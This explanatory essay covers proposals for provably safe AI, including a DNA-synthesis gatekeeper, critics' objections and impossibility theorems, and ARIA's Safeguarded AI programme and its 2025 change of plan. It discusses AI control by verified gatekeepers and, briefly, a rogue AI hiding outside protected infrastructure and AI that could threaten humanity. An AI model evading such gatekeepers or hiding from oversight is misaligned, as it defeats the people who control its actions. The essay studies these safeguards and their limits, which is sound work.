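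Omohundro later said he had in mind a list of permitted sequences, chosen by a biosafety board. This would stop the machine from making unknown pathogens as well as known ones. But researchers would have to wait for the board to approve each new sequence, approved pieces might still combine into something dangerous, and the board's decisions would rest on judgement instead of proof.

An example in the 2024 paper goes much further, with an AI that would accept sequences that are good for human health and reject any whose risk of harmful use exceeds a conservative limit. The specification would have to state which harms count, how likely they are allowed to be and over what period. With a limit of one in a million per order, a company filling 100,000 orders a year could cause harm about once a decade, which might be tolerable if the harm were a rash but not if it were a pandemic.

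The world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease. It would need to predict which proteins cells make from a sequence, what those proteins do in the body and whether a virus spreads between people. It would also have to cover what customers do with the DNA, since one laboratory might use a sequence to develop a vaccine and another might use it to make a weapon.

### Objections and replies

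Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that nobody will have such proofs soon. His basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

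In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly complained that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather examine the possible threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can challenge them. Omohundro added that engineers don't need to analyse every possible system, since they can choose designs that are easy to analyse, as chip designers do. This is a good reply for chips and power stations, but it doesn't extend to the human body, which nobody designed to be easy to analyse.

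Dickson illustrated how far biology is from such a model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The model would also need data about its starting state. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

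Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe for people. But their paper says that AI for biochemical design should release only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and the 2024 paper, which he also co-wrote, calls for an AI to limit the risk of each sequence. So the critics did not invent the broad proposal. One of Dickson's readers was still right to complain that Dickson had not addressed the narrow proposal, which does not require simulating human bodies.

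In another reply about complexity, Dalrymple and colleagues argued that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that such an AI would itself show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. They overlooked that a verifier needs a more accurate model to judge every sequence that anybody might order than an attacker needs to find one virus that works.

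Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help much with models and measurements until it was far beyond human level, which would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted that AI would soon write proofs about software automatically, and the work of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026 supports their prediction. That work doesn't refute Dickson, because the researchers were working with software and processors whose rules people already knew.

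He also asked how a laboratory would know that its physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Somebody might have altered a circuit, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed sealed hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, largely accepts the difficulty. In her May 2026 plan for a British research programme, *Safeguarded AI*, she lists it as an open problem and suggests cryptographic methods that might help.

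Another reader of Dickson's essay pointed out that it is much easier to prove that a program does its own job than to prove that it never harms anything else. For example, an AI might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database. To rule this out, the AI's developers would need a model of every database it might reach. Omohundro proposed protecting the infrastructure instead, by having the database's owner prove that no requests can corrupt it. This is far more practical to prove, but it helps only where owners have done so. Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure was potentially a huge problem.

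Hatfield-Dodds had also objected that large networks are too big to verify. A gatekeeper, a program that checks each proposed action and its proof, avoids this problem because it doesn't need to examine the network. But he doubted that ordinary verified programs could compete with machine learning. He also noted that anyone can turn a question-answering AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Omohundro thought people could get what they wanted from AI that only solves stated problems and supplies proofs. Because somebody else could still build the agent, he too wanted gatekeepers on dangerous equipment.

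### The impossibility theorems

Other critics say that mathematics itself rules out guaranteed safety. Most of their arguments go back to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. (The exceptions are properties that all programs have or none do.)

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program will ever launch a missile. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and launches a missile if and only if P finishes. The checker could then tell whether P finishes by checking the new program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

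In 2025 Melo and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to AI alignment. The theorem is about checkers that must give the right answer for every program, so it does not rule out a gatekeeper that rejects any program without a valid proof. Rejecting some safe programs makes the gatekeeper less useful but no less safe. Others have cited the result as evidence that nobody can guarantee safe behaviour, but Melo and colleagues themselves recommended building AI from components already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to check an arbitrary AI afterwards.

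Gödel's incompleteness theorem has the same limitation. It shows that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable, but it doesn't show that the safety of a particular machine is one of them. If engineers can't find a proof for one design, they can try another.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues more broadly that the whole approach of specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits. It shows that even simplified forms of the problem of an AI checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. This is a real obstacle for a general tool. But checking small neural networks is also NP-complete, and verifiers still settled all 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks in 2026.

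Young also uses information theory to argue that specifications have unavoidable limits. For example, a specification of 100 binary digits can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰ sets of preferences, but 1,000 yes-or-no questions about values have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, so no specification that short could describe everyone's preferences exactly. This limit is a problem for an AI that must respect everything people value, but a DNA machine that checks a list doesn't need to describe anyone's values.

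An even stronger claim is that a safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees. People who make this claim cite a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Roughly, the theorem is that the simplest of the best possible regulators respond in a fixed way to each state of the system they control. Many states can share the same response, so the regulator can be far simpler than the system. The seL4 kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code, confined a copy of Linux that had millions of lines.

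### ARIA changes its plan

The most serious attempt to build a gatekeeper came from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its programme director David Dalrymple, who was also lead author on the 2024 paper, set out the general idea in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) then described a programme to show that it could work. The programme now has a budget of £59 million.

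In this plan, AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification. They would also train a controller and search for a proof that it is safe, which a verified proof checker would then check. The theorem would have the form

for every set of conditions C in I, P(something unsafe happens, given C) ≤ p

where I contains all the conditions the controller might plausibly meet. In the fuel example, each C is a different chance that the stock grows. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a chance below one in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Under this rule, a controller that fails to prevent a blackout is not at fault, but one that causes a blackout is.

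ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce controllers that people could verify, and applications. It hoped to improve on existing practice in at least one area worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped more broadly for a worldwide agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until people had defences against rogue AI. In his simplified model of the competition between AI developers, such an agreement could hold if the defences took less than 15 years to develop and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

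ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the programme's machine learning work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed in 2025.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general AI systems would soon have most of the abilities he had wanted a special team to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

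Ammann, by then the programme's director, published the new plan in May 2026. She confirmed that the £18 million would go to tools. She said another reason for changing direction was that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

Ammann describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use at once. It would have a common language for models that combine software, physical processes and chance. Its database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and would also store certificates like the score in the fuel example. Other tools would help people examine specifications and look for hidden assumptions. Once AI writes the proofs, she expects most of the remaining risk to be in the specifications and assumptions.

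The first applications are in cybersecurity, partly because HACMS had shown that verified software could withstand determined attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, she suggests the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency.

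In August 2026, ARIA moved its Mathematics for Safe AI research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA says the area's remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding. In early December it was accepting applications from teams that want to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kosoy's project on the theory of learning as closed and one on certifying AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, as active. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

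### Out of reach, or overtaken?

A sceptic could read this history as an admission that the critics were right. ARIA set out to prove things about power grids but turned first to firewalls, whose surroundings are mostly software with known rules. It has not yet demonstrated a controller with a whole-system guarantee. The people who ran the programme also supplied the explanation for the change, and they have a reason to describe it favourably.

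Their explanation nevertheless fits what happened next. Within a year of the cancellation, general AI models had written proofs about 123 software libraries and about Signal, so a special team might well have spent £18 million developing abilities that arrived anyway. ARIA also kept funding theory about uncertain physical systems, which suggests it had not concluded that they were impossible to model. It stopped the machine-learning work before the main phase began, so the cancellation is not evidence that the work would have failed. The lower chance of an international agreement is a political obstacle that better mathematics would not have removed.

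Faster AI progress therefore explains ARIA's decision better than a discovery that guarantees are impossible. But AI improved mainly at writing proofs, and Dickson's main objections were about models and data, so a verified firewall won't resolve them, however well it works. A verified controller for part of a real electricity grid would be a much better test, because its designers would have to predict demand, weather and broken equipment, and people could compare the proven limit on failures with the grid's record over several years. Even a success there would be little evidence about whether the broad version of the DNA machine could work, because that machine's designers would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does inside a human body.
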